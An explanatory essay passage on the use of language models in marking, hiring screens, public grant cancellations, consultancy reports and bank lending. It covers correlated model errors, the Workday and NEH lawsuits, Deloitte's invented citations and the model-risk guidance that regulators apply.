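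Running a model again would not have helped either, because each model's marks barely changed when it marked 165 assignments five times. Agreement between the models did not mean they were accurate, since they agreed most at Manchester Met, where their marks were furthest from the human marks.

### Why the Cambridge result did not transfer

Models whose marks cluster in the low 60s will appear accurate wherever most human marks are close to that range. This was the case at Cambridge, where 53% of the assignments were upper seconds. To test whether this explained the weighted average's smaller error at Cambridge, Corsi and colleagues recalculated the errors as if Cambridge and Manchester Met had the same mix of degree classes. The error was 3.1 points larger at Manchester Met, and the mix of classes accounted for only 0.4 points of that. The other 2.7 points came from larger errors on work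 in the same class. Among upper seconds, the panel's error was 2.4 points at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Met.

The study does not establish why. Cambridge supplied exam essays, while Manchester Met's coursework included research reports, case studies and reflective writing, but assignment type did not predict the size of the error within a university. Manchester Met's staff may apply their criteria in a way the models don't detect, or their marks may vary more.

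The choice of prompt didn't transfer well between universities either. Including the full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points overall, but Gemini's best prompt at Cambridge included it. A prompt's rank at one university had almost no consistent relationship to its rank at another, though some of that is noise because the comparison included only 27 Cambridge assignments. The explicit warning against bunching improved no model and made Claude worse.

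### What human disagreement does to the comparison

Each assignment had one agreed mark, so the researchers could not measure how closely two markers would have agreed. They cite older research in which first and second markers' marks on compulsory psychology units correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93. GPT's correlation of 0.67 at Cambridge falls within that range, but the models' results at the other two universities are at the bottom of it or below.

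This range is too wide to show how good GPT's 0.67 is. If two equally reliable markers make independent errors and their marks correlate at r, even a perfect judge's marks would correlate at only √r with either marker's. That ceiling is 0.69 when r is 0.47, which GPT's 0.67 would almost match, but 0.96 when r is 0.93, which is well above it. Claude's 0.43 at Manchester Met is poor in both cases, unless marks there were less consistent than any in the older research.

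Unreliable human marks also explain some of the bunching. A very high mark is probably partly luck, so a perfect judge would tend to mark the same essay lower. With r = 0.47, if two essays' human marks were ten points apart, the perfect judge's marks would be 4.7 points apart on average. The models' marks are only 2.5 to 3 points apart, so they seem to bunch more than they should.

The models' marks also depended on different things than the staff's marks did. Measurable features of the writing, such as vocabulary and length, together with the university, accounted for 38.5% of the variation in the panel's marks and 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Noise in the human marks and averaging across the models both widen that gap. But sentence complexity and readability predicted all three models' marks and had no detectable relationship with the human marks. Students could learn to write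 in ways that raise the models' marks, and Corsi and colleagues point out that such features vary with a student's language background.

### Do different models reject different applicants?

Employers that screen applicants with different models might expect those models to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other (Stanford's HELM) with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer, using only the questions both got wrong so that two models wouldn't seem similar just because both were usually right.

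Each HELM question has three wrong options, so if two models' errors were random, their wrong answers would match a third of the time. The actual rate was 60%. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, random errors would match 12.7% of the time, and the actual rate was 42%.

Sharing a developer raised the match rate by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on the other leaderboard. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect than a shared developer. If both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their errors matched about 13.5 points more often. The questions may explain part of the accuracy effect. Those that strong models still miss probably include some with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, and any competent model would tend to fail them in the same way.

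Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs suited 30 job advertisements, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings themselves. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. As with the essays, mistakes in the human ratings inflate this correlation.

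### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on one model, or on models so alike that an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects will probably fail with the others too. Suppose that 1,000 qualified people all apply to the same five employers, and that each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them:

| How the five employers screen | Wrong rejections in total | People whom all five reject |
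|---|---|---|
| Independently, each 20% wrong | 1,000 | fewer than 1 |
| One shared model, 20% wrong | 1,000 | 200 |
| One shared model, 5% wrong | 250 | 50 |

Each employer turns away 200 qualified people in both of the first two rows, so no employer could tell them apart from its own records. A shared model can still be an improvement, as the last row shows. It makes a quarter as many mistakes as the independent screeners, and most applicants gain from that, but 50 people get no interview anywhere, compared with almost nobody under independent screening.

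Kim and colleagues used their CV ratings to simulate such a market, with each employer interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every employer used the same model, the same three quarters of applicants would get no interviews. If 20 employers each chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get none (0.75²⁰). When the 20 employers used a varied set of models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

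Averaging several models can make different employers' errors more alike. Suppose two employers each average three models, with none in common, and the errors of any two of the six models have a correlation of 0.65. Averaging shrinks only the part of the error that the models don't share, so the correlation between the two employers' errors is 0.65/(0.65 + 0.35/3), or about 0.85. Averaging would make each employer slightly more accurate, but an applicant wrongly rejected by one would have less chance of a different answer from the other.

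The results change if each employer has a fixed number of jobs to fill. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs at 30 employers. When all the employers used the same model, the applicants who were hired got employers higher on their own lists. If two employers have the same ranking, they both want the same person first. That person can choose between them, and the other job goes to the next applicant. If their rankings are unrelated, the employers would often want different people, each of whom might have only one offer. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, two members of the team, had predicted this effect in earlier theoretical work. However, the measure leaves out everyone who was not hired.

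A shared model also helped people who could not send many applications. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model. Employers did worse with a single shared model, which left more of the best-rated applicants without a job than a variety of models did. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies. Accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, but accuracy mattered more for employers than variety.

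Human screening also has flaws. If recruiters disagree as much as university markers do, an applicant's chances depend partly on who reads the CV. That is unfair in any one decision, but an applicant rejected by one employer still has a fresh chance with the next. Recruiters can also share prejudices, such as a dislike of career gaps, and then their rejections overlap much as the models' do.

### Mobley v. Workday

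In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed a US lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many employers. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he received rejections outside business hours and within an hour of applying.

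In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed him to argue *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. She also rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency. The plaintiffs' remaining argument is that employers delegate part of their hiring to Workday's tools.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lets the plaintiffs notify other people that they can join the age claim against Workday. The group covers applicants aged 40 or over who have used Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom its tools allegedly did not recommend. The order describes one tool that compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match as "strong",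 "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend or screen out anyone, and that employers can switch off its AI features or ignore them. The judge found that the plaintiffs' allegations and Workday's own description of the tool met the low standard at this stage, which is close to asking whether the claim is plausible. Workday can ask her to break up the group once both sides have exchanged evidence.

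The case moved on in 2026 without reaching the central question:

- In March, the judge ruled that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive reports.
- On 22 June, she let claims under California law proceed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday could be liable for its own conduct even if its customers are not. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not had permission to add it.
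- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends. Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) that the exchange of evidence was still under way.

None of these rulings finds that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a company spokesperson says that the tools look only at job qualifications and that customers keep full control of hiring.

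Mobley's long run of rejections is consistent with monoculture but is weak evidence by itself. If each application had an independent 3% chance of leading to an interview, about 5% of people who sent 100 applications would get no interviews (0.97¹⁰⁰). Workday has speculated that the case could cover hundreds of millions of applicants, and in a group that large many people would have such a record by chance. A comparison of how often the tools favour older and younger applicants with similar qualifications would be stronger evidence, and the plaintiffs can now seek such data from Workday.

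### Is an accurate score enough?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object to systems that predict what an individual will do and use the prediction to decide how to treat that person. They would object even to a hiring tool shown to be accurate for every age group. They examined eight prominent examples, including COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and argue that such systems fail by their own developers' standards.

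One objection Wang and her colleagues raise is that a system rarely predicts what the organisation cares about. An employer wants people who will do good work, but its data may record only whom earlier managers promoted. Even a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A university that knows a student will probably fail must still decide whether to refuse them a place or give them a tutor. People's lives are also hard to predict, and applicants who learn what a system rewards will change their CVs to suit it. People it rejects may have no practical way to contest the forecast. Wang and her colleagues therefore want developers to have to show that a system isn't harmful.

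The natural reply is that human recruiters must meet the same test. They also make predictions, rely on proxies such as a well-known university, and rarely give rejected applicants a reason they could challenge. An employer that replaces an accurate tool with a less accurate recruiter turns away more people who are qualified, and it is not obvious that anyone is treated with more dignity.

This reply seems right, but comparing accuracy leaves out other differences between recruiters and models. A popular tool can repeat the same mistake across a whole industry, while one recruiter's mistakes affect one employer's applicants. A recruiter can also listen to an explanation for a gap in someone's career. And an employer that gives up prediction has alternatives to unaided judgement. It could set a short work test, or publish its minimum requirements and hold a lottery among everyone who meets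 them. A lottery would also stop the same people from being rejected everywhere.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to essay marking, because a mark judges work the student has already done. The marks still need to be accurate, and at two of the three universities the models were barely better than giving everyone the average. For hiring, there is little evidence on either side. Kim and colleagues compared models with human ratings of CVs, not with how people performed once hired. An employer could start to test this by having recruiters score a random sample of applications without seeing the model's scores, hiring some people favoured only by the recruiters and some favoured only by the model, and tracking how they perform.

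## Public spending decisions that relied on chatbot output

A public body that withdraws a grant or acts on a consultant's advice is using public money under powers limited by law, so the people affected can demand an explanation. Language models were involved in two such cases in 2025. American officials used ChatGPT to classify humanities grants and cancelled more than 1,400 of them. In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte gave a government department a report that cited works that did not exist.

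### How the officials chose grants to cancel

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, teaching and public programmes. In April 2025 it cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that President Trump set up on taking office, directed the cuts.

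Scholarly associations sued, as did the Authors Guild and several individual scholars. The court joined the two cases on 14 May 2025, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records. In January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned two DOGE staff members, Nate Cavanaugh and Justin Fox, under oath. The ACLS (the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs) has published the transcripts. From this testimony and the court's ruling, The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* describes most of the process:

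1. Fox and Cavanaugh gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.) They told it to "respond factually", to begin with "Yes." or "No." and to add a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. They did not tell it what they meant by DEI.
2. They used the answers to sort the grants into spreadsheets.
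3. They picked grants to cancel. Both men testified that they were looking for grants that promoted DEI and for others that they believed added to the national debt.
4. The recipients got letters with the signature of Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman. DOGE had put it there.

According to The Spokesman-Review, the humanities organisations argued in court that DOGE had ended the grants en masse without considering each one individually. Neither man had a background in the humanities or much experience of government. In the *Video-Recorded Deposition of Justin Fox* (2026), Fox describes the spreadsheets as mainly a way to coordinate feedback on grants, so people did discuss the lists. But someone who reviews a list of labels without opening the applications can catch only the mistakes that are obvious from the description.

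The labels' effect on the result is harder to determine. A "Yes" counted against a grant, but a "No" did not protect it, because the officials also wanted to reduce spending. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, according to PBS. If at least 1,000 of the cancelled grants dated from those years, the officials kept fewer than 4% of that administration's grants, and ChatGPT's answers cannot have made much difference to most of them. The labels may have served more to justify cuts the officials would have made anyway than to choose which grants to cut.

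### The government's case and the ruling

Government lawyers argued that the cuts were a lawful way to carry out two executive orders, one from January 2025 against "wasteful" DEI programmes and one from February that set up DOGE's drive to save money. They said the administration was entitled to stop funding DEI and to reduce discretionary spending in line with its own priorities. They also argued that any classification of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing and not the government's.

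In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs. She accepted that a new administration may pursue lawful funding priorities of its own, but found that these cuts were unlawful for three reasons:

- They violated the First Amendment, because officials had picked out grants for the viewpoint they associated with them.
- They violated the equal protection guarantee of the Fifth Amendment.
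- Congress had given DOGE no authority to end the endowment's grants, and DOGE, not the endowment, had ended them.

She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and compared the attempt to blame it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". The officials had chosen the tool, written the question and acted on the answers.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from cancelling the grants, though the government does not have to pay the money immediately. On the day of the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a related case over cuts to research grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. Declining to hear a case does not mean the Court endorses the lower court's decision.

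None of the three grounds depends on how accurate ChatGPT was. DOGE would have lacked authority over the grants even if every label had been right, and a more accurate way of finding disfavoured viewpoints would have made the discrimination more thorough. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that agencies must validate a model before using it, but it does show that officials remain responsible for classifications a model produces for them.

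### Why the labels looked like evidence

Each of the spreadsheet's 1,400 rows has the same question, a clear answer and a short reason. This shows that the officials treated the grants alike, but it can make the review look careful even if the question was a bad one.

This question was a poor match for the decision. The January order concerned DEI programmes and preferences, which are government actions such as favouring some groups over others. The officials asked whether each grant related *at all* to DEI, which is a question about subject matter. Under that wording, *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, received the DEI label, WTOP News reports. One could defend "Yes" because the book concerns a persecuted minority, but that answer doesn't show whether the grant paid for a preference. The cancelled grants also included a book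 about HIV in prisons and a virtual reality project on Indigenous culture at two national park sites.

The answer format made the problem worse, because ChatGPT could not reply that a description was too short to judge and had to give its answer before its explanation. A chatbot writes one word at a time, so unless it reasons before replying, it writes the explanation to fit the answer it has already given. With about twenty words, ChatGPT could do little more than repeat a phrase from the description.

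Labelling more rows does not make any one label more likely to be right. If ChatGPT took DEI to include any project about a minority, it probably wrongly labelled hundreds of projects as DEI. Because the question was flawed, asking it again or asking three more chatbots might have produced the same labels.

Even a classifier that is usually right can be wrong about most of the grants it flags. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 grants really fit a policy, and that a model says "Yes" to 95 of those 100 and to 20% of the other 900:

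| | Model says "Yes" | Model says "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Grant fits the policy | 95 | 5 |
| Grant does not fit | 180 | 720 |

The model is right about 815 of the 1,000 grants, or 82%, but only 95 of the 275 it flagged (35%) fit the policy. An official who cancels every grant marked "Yes" will be wrong about two times in three. The spreadsheet would look the same if 95% of the flagged grants fit, so officials can only tell by comparing some of the labels with the applications. If two people who knew the policy had read the applications for 50 flagged grants, they would probably have found that only about 17 fit, and officials would have known of the problem within a few days. If the two readers had often disagreed, the officials would have learned that their category was too vague for any model to apply.

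### Deloitte's missing sources

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise people on unemployment benefits for missing appointments and other obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of, which turned out not to exist. He then found about twenty errors, including an invented quotation from a judge in a case about Robodebt, an earlier scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from benefit recipients, and alerted the press.

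In October the department published a corrected version. Deloitte admitted that some footnotes and references were wrong, removed the invented quotation and the references to works that don't exist, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In the new version, Deloitte also disclosed for the first time that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the disclosure, the tool helped to check whether the framework's computer code matched its requirements, a different task from finding sources. Deloitte did not publicly confirm that AI had invented the references. That is still the most likely explanation, since an invented book with a real author and a plausible title is a typical language model error. In the benchmark on Colombian law, only about half of the legal norms that models cited were correct.

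The department said the review's substance and recommendations were unchanged. This could well be true, because much of the review concerned how the software worked, and a false footnote about constitutional law doesn't change whether the software had faults. Rudge himself was reluctant to dismiss the whole report, because its conclusions agreed with much of the other evidence.

But he also noticed that the corrected version sometimes replaced one false reference with several new ones. A writer who had read a source and copied its title wrongly would only need to correct the title. If several new sources are needed, the original claim probably did not rest on any particular source, and someone went looking for support afterwards. Sources found this way may be good, but they are weaker support because a person searching for evidence for a claim is less likely to report the evidence against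 it.

The first version lacked *traceability*, the ability to follow a claim back to the document and passage that support it. Deloitte itself criticised the framework for having rules that could not be traced to the legislation behind them. If each recommendation is linked to its evidence, the department can remove a false source and see which recommendations lose support and which can be kept. Without those links, it has only the consultant's assurance that nothing important depended on the false source.

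### What a client could ask for

Disclosure alone would have given the department limited protection. If the July report had mentioned GPT-4o, the department might have read the footnotes more suspiciously, but a disclosure about checking computer code would not have led anyone to check the legal references. A contract could instead require the supplier to provide a copy of the source for each reference and identify the passage it relied on. This would immediately expose an invented book, whether a chatbot or a consultant made it up.

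The client can also check a sample of the references. Suppose 14 of a report's 140 references are false. If someone looks up 20 chosen at random, the chance of missing every false one is about 10%. At five minutes each, the check takes under two hours, which is very little time for a contract worth A$440,000. Finding one false reference would be reason to check the other 120. Even when a cited court judgment exists, the report may misrepresent it, so someone also needs to read the judgment.

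Having to repay part of the fee gives consultants some incentive to be careful, but it does little for people on benefits if a department has already acted on bad advice.

### Deciding and advising

Deloitte's errors were easier for outsiders to find. The report was public, and anyone with access to a library catalogue could check whether a book existed. Rudge needed only to know his own field to spot the errors. The grant recipients could not see ChatGPT's labels. A letter of 1 April 2025 to one organisation, quoted by PBS, gave the reason that the endowment was "repurposing its funding allocations in a new direction" to further the president's agenda. A historian who received such a letter could not have replied that ChatGPT had misread a description, because the letter mentioned neither. The details came out only after a lawsuit and months of legal exchanges.

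The mistakes also took effect at different points. Deloitte was advising the department, which could still reject a recommendation, ask for better evidence or commission another review. The department remained responsible for how it used the advice, as it should with decision support, but it published the report without noticing the errors. At the endowment, the lawful decision-maker played almost no part. ChatGPT's label went into a spreadsheet, and the recipient then got a letter ending the grant.

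For these reasons, an untested classification used to make decisions is more dangerous than untraceable sources. Such sources can also do great harm if the reader has no means or motive to check them, and a busy department that has paid for expert advice may have little of either.

### Does the public deserve a reason or a record?

Both cases raise the question of what a public body owes the people its decisions affect. One answer is that it owes them reasons it can defend. An agency holds its powers for particular purposes, so it should be able to name the rule it applied and the facts that made the rule apply to someone. The person can then dispute the facts, or argue that the rule doesn't cover their case or that the agency had no right to adopt it.

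Even a correct model output doesn't explain a decision to the person it affects. Suppose a grant paid for something that a lawful policy excluded, and ChatGPT labelled it "Yes". From the label alone, the recipient can't tell which part of the project was at fault or whether a small change would have saved it. ChatGPT's one-line explanation isn't enough either, unless an official has checked it and is prepared to defend it. When GPT-4 gave reasons for its advice on health innovations, screeners followed the advice more often, but their decisions were no better than with the advice alone.

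Combining models can make reasons harder to give. Suppose an agency may cancel a grant only if the policy covers it and its terms allow cancellation, and three models each judge both conditions:

| | Policy covers the grant | Terms allow cancellation | Cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | No | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the models finds that each condition is met, which means the agency should cancel, but a majority also votes against cancelling. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*, and it can arise in any group that votes, including a panel of judges. Judges, however, can discuss their disagreements and publish opinions that explain them. If an agency collects only the models' votes on whether to cancel, it won't detect the conflict. If it also collects their votes on the conditions, it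 has to decide beforehand which votes will determine the decision.

People who favour using models in government can fairly reply that officials' own judgement is often worse documented. An official may cancel a grant because of a hunch, a grudge or the order in which the files came up, and write a respectable reason afterwards, and nobody can rerun that decision to test it. If an agency keeps the prompt, the text that the model read, the model version and every answer, a court or an auditor can find out exactly what the agency asked. They can also run experiments, such as changing "Jewish writers" to "Russian writers" in the description of the anthology to see whether the label changes.

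The NEH case offers some support for this. The prompt that officials gave ChatGPT survived, so the judge could quote it word for word, and it became some of the strongest evidence against the government. Many of the messages that officials sent each other on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, did not survive, so anyone who wants to know what they said has to rely on their memories. The plaintiffs asked the court to penalise the government for failing to preserve those messages. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* summarises their motion, which relies on McDonald's testimony that he set his messages to disappear after "a matter of days" and alleges that Cavanaugh used Signal to share weekly "deletions scorecards" that tracked the cancelled grants. Fox testified that Signal had deleted his messages with Cavanaugh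 and other colleagues by default, but that he had never used his personal phone for work on the endowment.

Even so, a complete log of prompts and answers would not have shown why the officials cancelled grants that ChatGPT had marked "No", or whether they would have kept any grant regardless of its answer. The log can also become less useful if the company withdraws or updates the model. A consistent procedure can still be unfair, and a good record makes the unfairness easier to prove but does not prevent it.

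The reply is therefore a strong argument for keeping records, but not for treating an output as a reason. An agency can have both records and reasons if a model flags grants for attention and an official then reads each application, writes down which rule applies and which passage brings the grant under it, and signs the result. At twenty minutes per application, one person could review 1,400 grants in about twelve working weeks. That is little time for decisions worth more than $100 million, and having to write down their reasons might have led the officials to drop some of them.

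## Rules on validation, human oversight and responsibility

The judge in the humanities case didn't need to consider whether anyone had tested ChatGPT's labels, because the cuts were unlawful either way. Banking regulators ask about testing, and American banks have had detailed guidance on it since 2011. European law focuses on people who face a decision that no human really made. Newer American rules partly address both testing and such decisions, but differ on whether they cover a model that only advises.

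### What the 2011 bank guidance asked for

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risks of models. Bankers know it by the Federal Reserve's number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017 with some changes, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

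The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be judgements as long as the output is a quantity. A language model that reads a loan application and returns "6% chance of default" arguably fits this definition. One that returns a paragraph of advice probably does not, although banks should still control such methods rigorously, according to a footnote.

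Four practices do most of the work:

- *Effective challenge* is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. They need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to be heard.
- *Independent validation* means that people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the verdict, check that it works for its intended purpose. They do this before first use, and the bank reviews each model at least once a year.
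- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's estimates with what happened. Back-testing is the main form, and uses a period that played no part in building the model.
- *Ongoing monitoring* checks that the model still works as customers, products and markets change. It includes comparing the model with alternatives and studying *overrides*, the cases where staff set its output aside.

The guidance also warns that a sound model is risky when misapplied. A model that predicts mortgage defaults well may be useless for restaurant loans. The guidance adds that a model's users are unlikely to challenge it properly, because people seldom question results that suit them. A lending manager with a sales target has little reason to complain about a panel that approves too many loans.

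### The replacement leaves out generative AI

The three regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, outcomes analysis and monitoring but is less demanding. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it drops the annual review. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Validation now depends more on the rigour of the review than on the reviewers' position in the organisation, but reviewers still need enough independence to be objective.

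A footnote in the regulators' guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Sullivan & Cromwell point out that a bank's general duties to manage risk still cover these tools. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticises the guidance for leaving banks to sort out the hard questions themselves. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models on the day the new guidance was issued, according to its bulletin.

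The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. (The title is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence.) The framework covers credit decisions and is aimed mostly at generative and agentic systems. The OCC tells examiners to give more weight to the consequences of failure, how much the system does by itself and how closely people supervise it than to how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

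The OCC's AI supervisory framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the top tier, "critical", includes real-time credit decisions and the next, "high", includes AI-assisted underwriting. A panel of AI models that advises a loan officer would presumably fall in the "high" tier. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the tiers have no fixed controls or compulsory scoring formula.

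The OCC's AI framework creates no new duties for banks. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC does not even expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator and notes that it mostly lists what a bank "may" or "could" do.

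Examiners are asking banks about their use of AI anyway. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that they had begun asking banks to map where they use AI, in areas such as lending. By October they also wanted to know whether humans remained involved in key decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

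Oddly, a large bank has fuller guidance on validating a conventional credit scorecard than on validating three chatbots that do the same job. Most of the old procedure fits language models well enough, and banks are free to use it, though the parts that fit badly give some reason for the exclusion.

### Applying the steps to a panel of loan advisers

Suppose a bank asks three language models to read each small-business application and estimate the chance of default within a year. Software takes the median and shows it to a loan officer, who decides. Under the 2011 steps, the bank would do the following:

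1. *Write down the purpose.* The panel estimates one-year defaults on small-business loans, so nobody may use it for mortgages without further checks. The bank lists the panel in its inventory, with each model's version, the prompt and the rule for combining answers. Changing any of these changes the panel.
2. *Check whether the method makes sense.* Validators make small changes to applications and watch the estimates. If reversing the order of two documents moves an estimate from 4% to 9%, the panel is unstable.
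3. *Compare it with an alternative.* The obvious one is the bank's existing scorecard. The FDIC's text warns that a close match can give false comfort.
4. *Compare estimates with outcomes.* If the panel gave 1,000 approved loans an average risk of 4%, about 40 should default. Were defaults independent, chance alone would usually keep the number between 28 and 52, so 70 would need an explanation. Defaults cluster in a recession, which makes the real range wider.
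5. *Study the overrides.* If officers' changes consistently improve on the panel, the panel needs revision.

The bank never learns whether a refused loan would have been repaid. An officer who overrides the panel only to refuse loans could therefore be wrong for years without the bank's records showing it.

Under both versions of the guidance, banks should also consider risk across models, including from shared data, assumptions or methods. In a conventional bank, the mortgage and credit-card models might rely on the same unemployment forecast. Shared risk is the central problem in a panel of language models, because the members' errors overlap. A bank that validated three models separately and found each acceptable would miss this overlap, so it has to validate the panel's median as well as its members.

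Another language model could help with the effective challenge by looking for faults, and it has no sales target. But it may share the panel's mistakes, and it cannot stop the head of lending from using the panel, so somebody with authority has to act on the faults it finds.

### Undisclosed training data and supplier updates

The guidance covers models that banks buy from suppliers. The FDIC's text tells banks to obtain information on the data used to develop such a model and to judge whether it represents their own customers. A supplier of credit scores can usually say which loans it used and from which years. The companies behind the leading language models disclose far less. A bank that knows only that a model was trained on a large share of the public internet cannot judge how well the data represents its borrowers.

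Secrecy also exposes back-testing to data leakage, because the bank can't tell whether a model's training data included reports of which local firms later closed. The bank can remove firms' names, but a distinctive business may still be recognisable. Loans made after all three models finished training are safer evidence, provided the models can't search the web.

Under the guidance, banks should rely more on sensitivity tests, comparisons with other models and their own outcomes when a supplier will not disclose how its model works. For a language model, these provide nearly all the available evidence. That evidence may be enough, since validators can find that a model underestimates defaults among restaurants without knowing how it works. But they need that knowledge to predict where it will fail next, when conditions are unlike anything in the test.

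Supplier updates are harder to manage. Under the 2011 text, a bank should validate material changes before using them, let only approved people alter the code, and log every alteration. A bank that reaches a model over the internet controls none of this, because the supplier can change or withdraw the model.

If each of the three suppliers replaces its model once a year, at evenly spaced dates, the panel changes every four months. The bank needs a year to see whether the first loans default, and by then the suppliers have replaced all three models. The bank's results therefore always come from a panel that is no longer in use.

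According to Steptoe, the OCC's framework recognises that validating such systems once may not be enough. Organisations can partly address this problem. A contract can guarantee notice of changes and continued access to the old version for some months. The 2011 text also recommends running an adjusted model alongside the original, as Penda could with a successor to GPT-4o. Rescoring past applications would quickly show how much the answers have changed, and early signs such as missed payments in the first three months can appear before the next update. The bank can also run open-weight models on its own computers, where nobody else can change them, but it would still not know what data they were trained on, and they may be less accurate.

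A third difficulty is that a median doesn't come with reasons. American equal-credit law requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give the specific main reasons for the refusal, or to tell the applicant how to get them. One model may have estimated a high risk because of weak cash flow, another because the firm is new, and the third because of a late tax payment. With three models, the median is always one model's answer, so the bank could quote that model's explanation, but an officer would first have to check it against the file, as with the cancelled grants.

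### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the use of personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is an online refusal of credit. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

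In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed an apparent loophole in Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing (SCHUFA, C-634/21). The wording seemed to let a lender have software calculate a score and an employee press the button, then argue that a human had made the decision.

A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen and the agency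 would not have to explain it.

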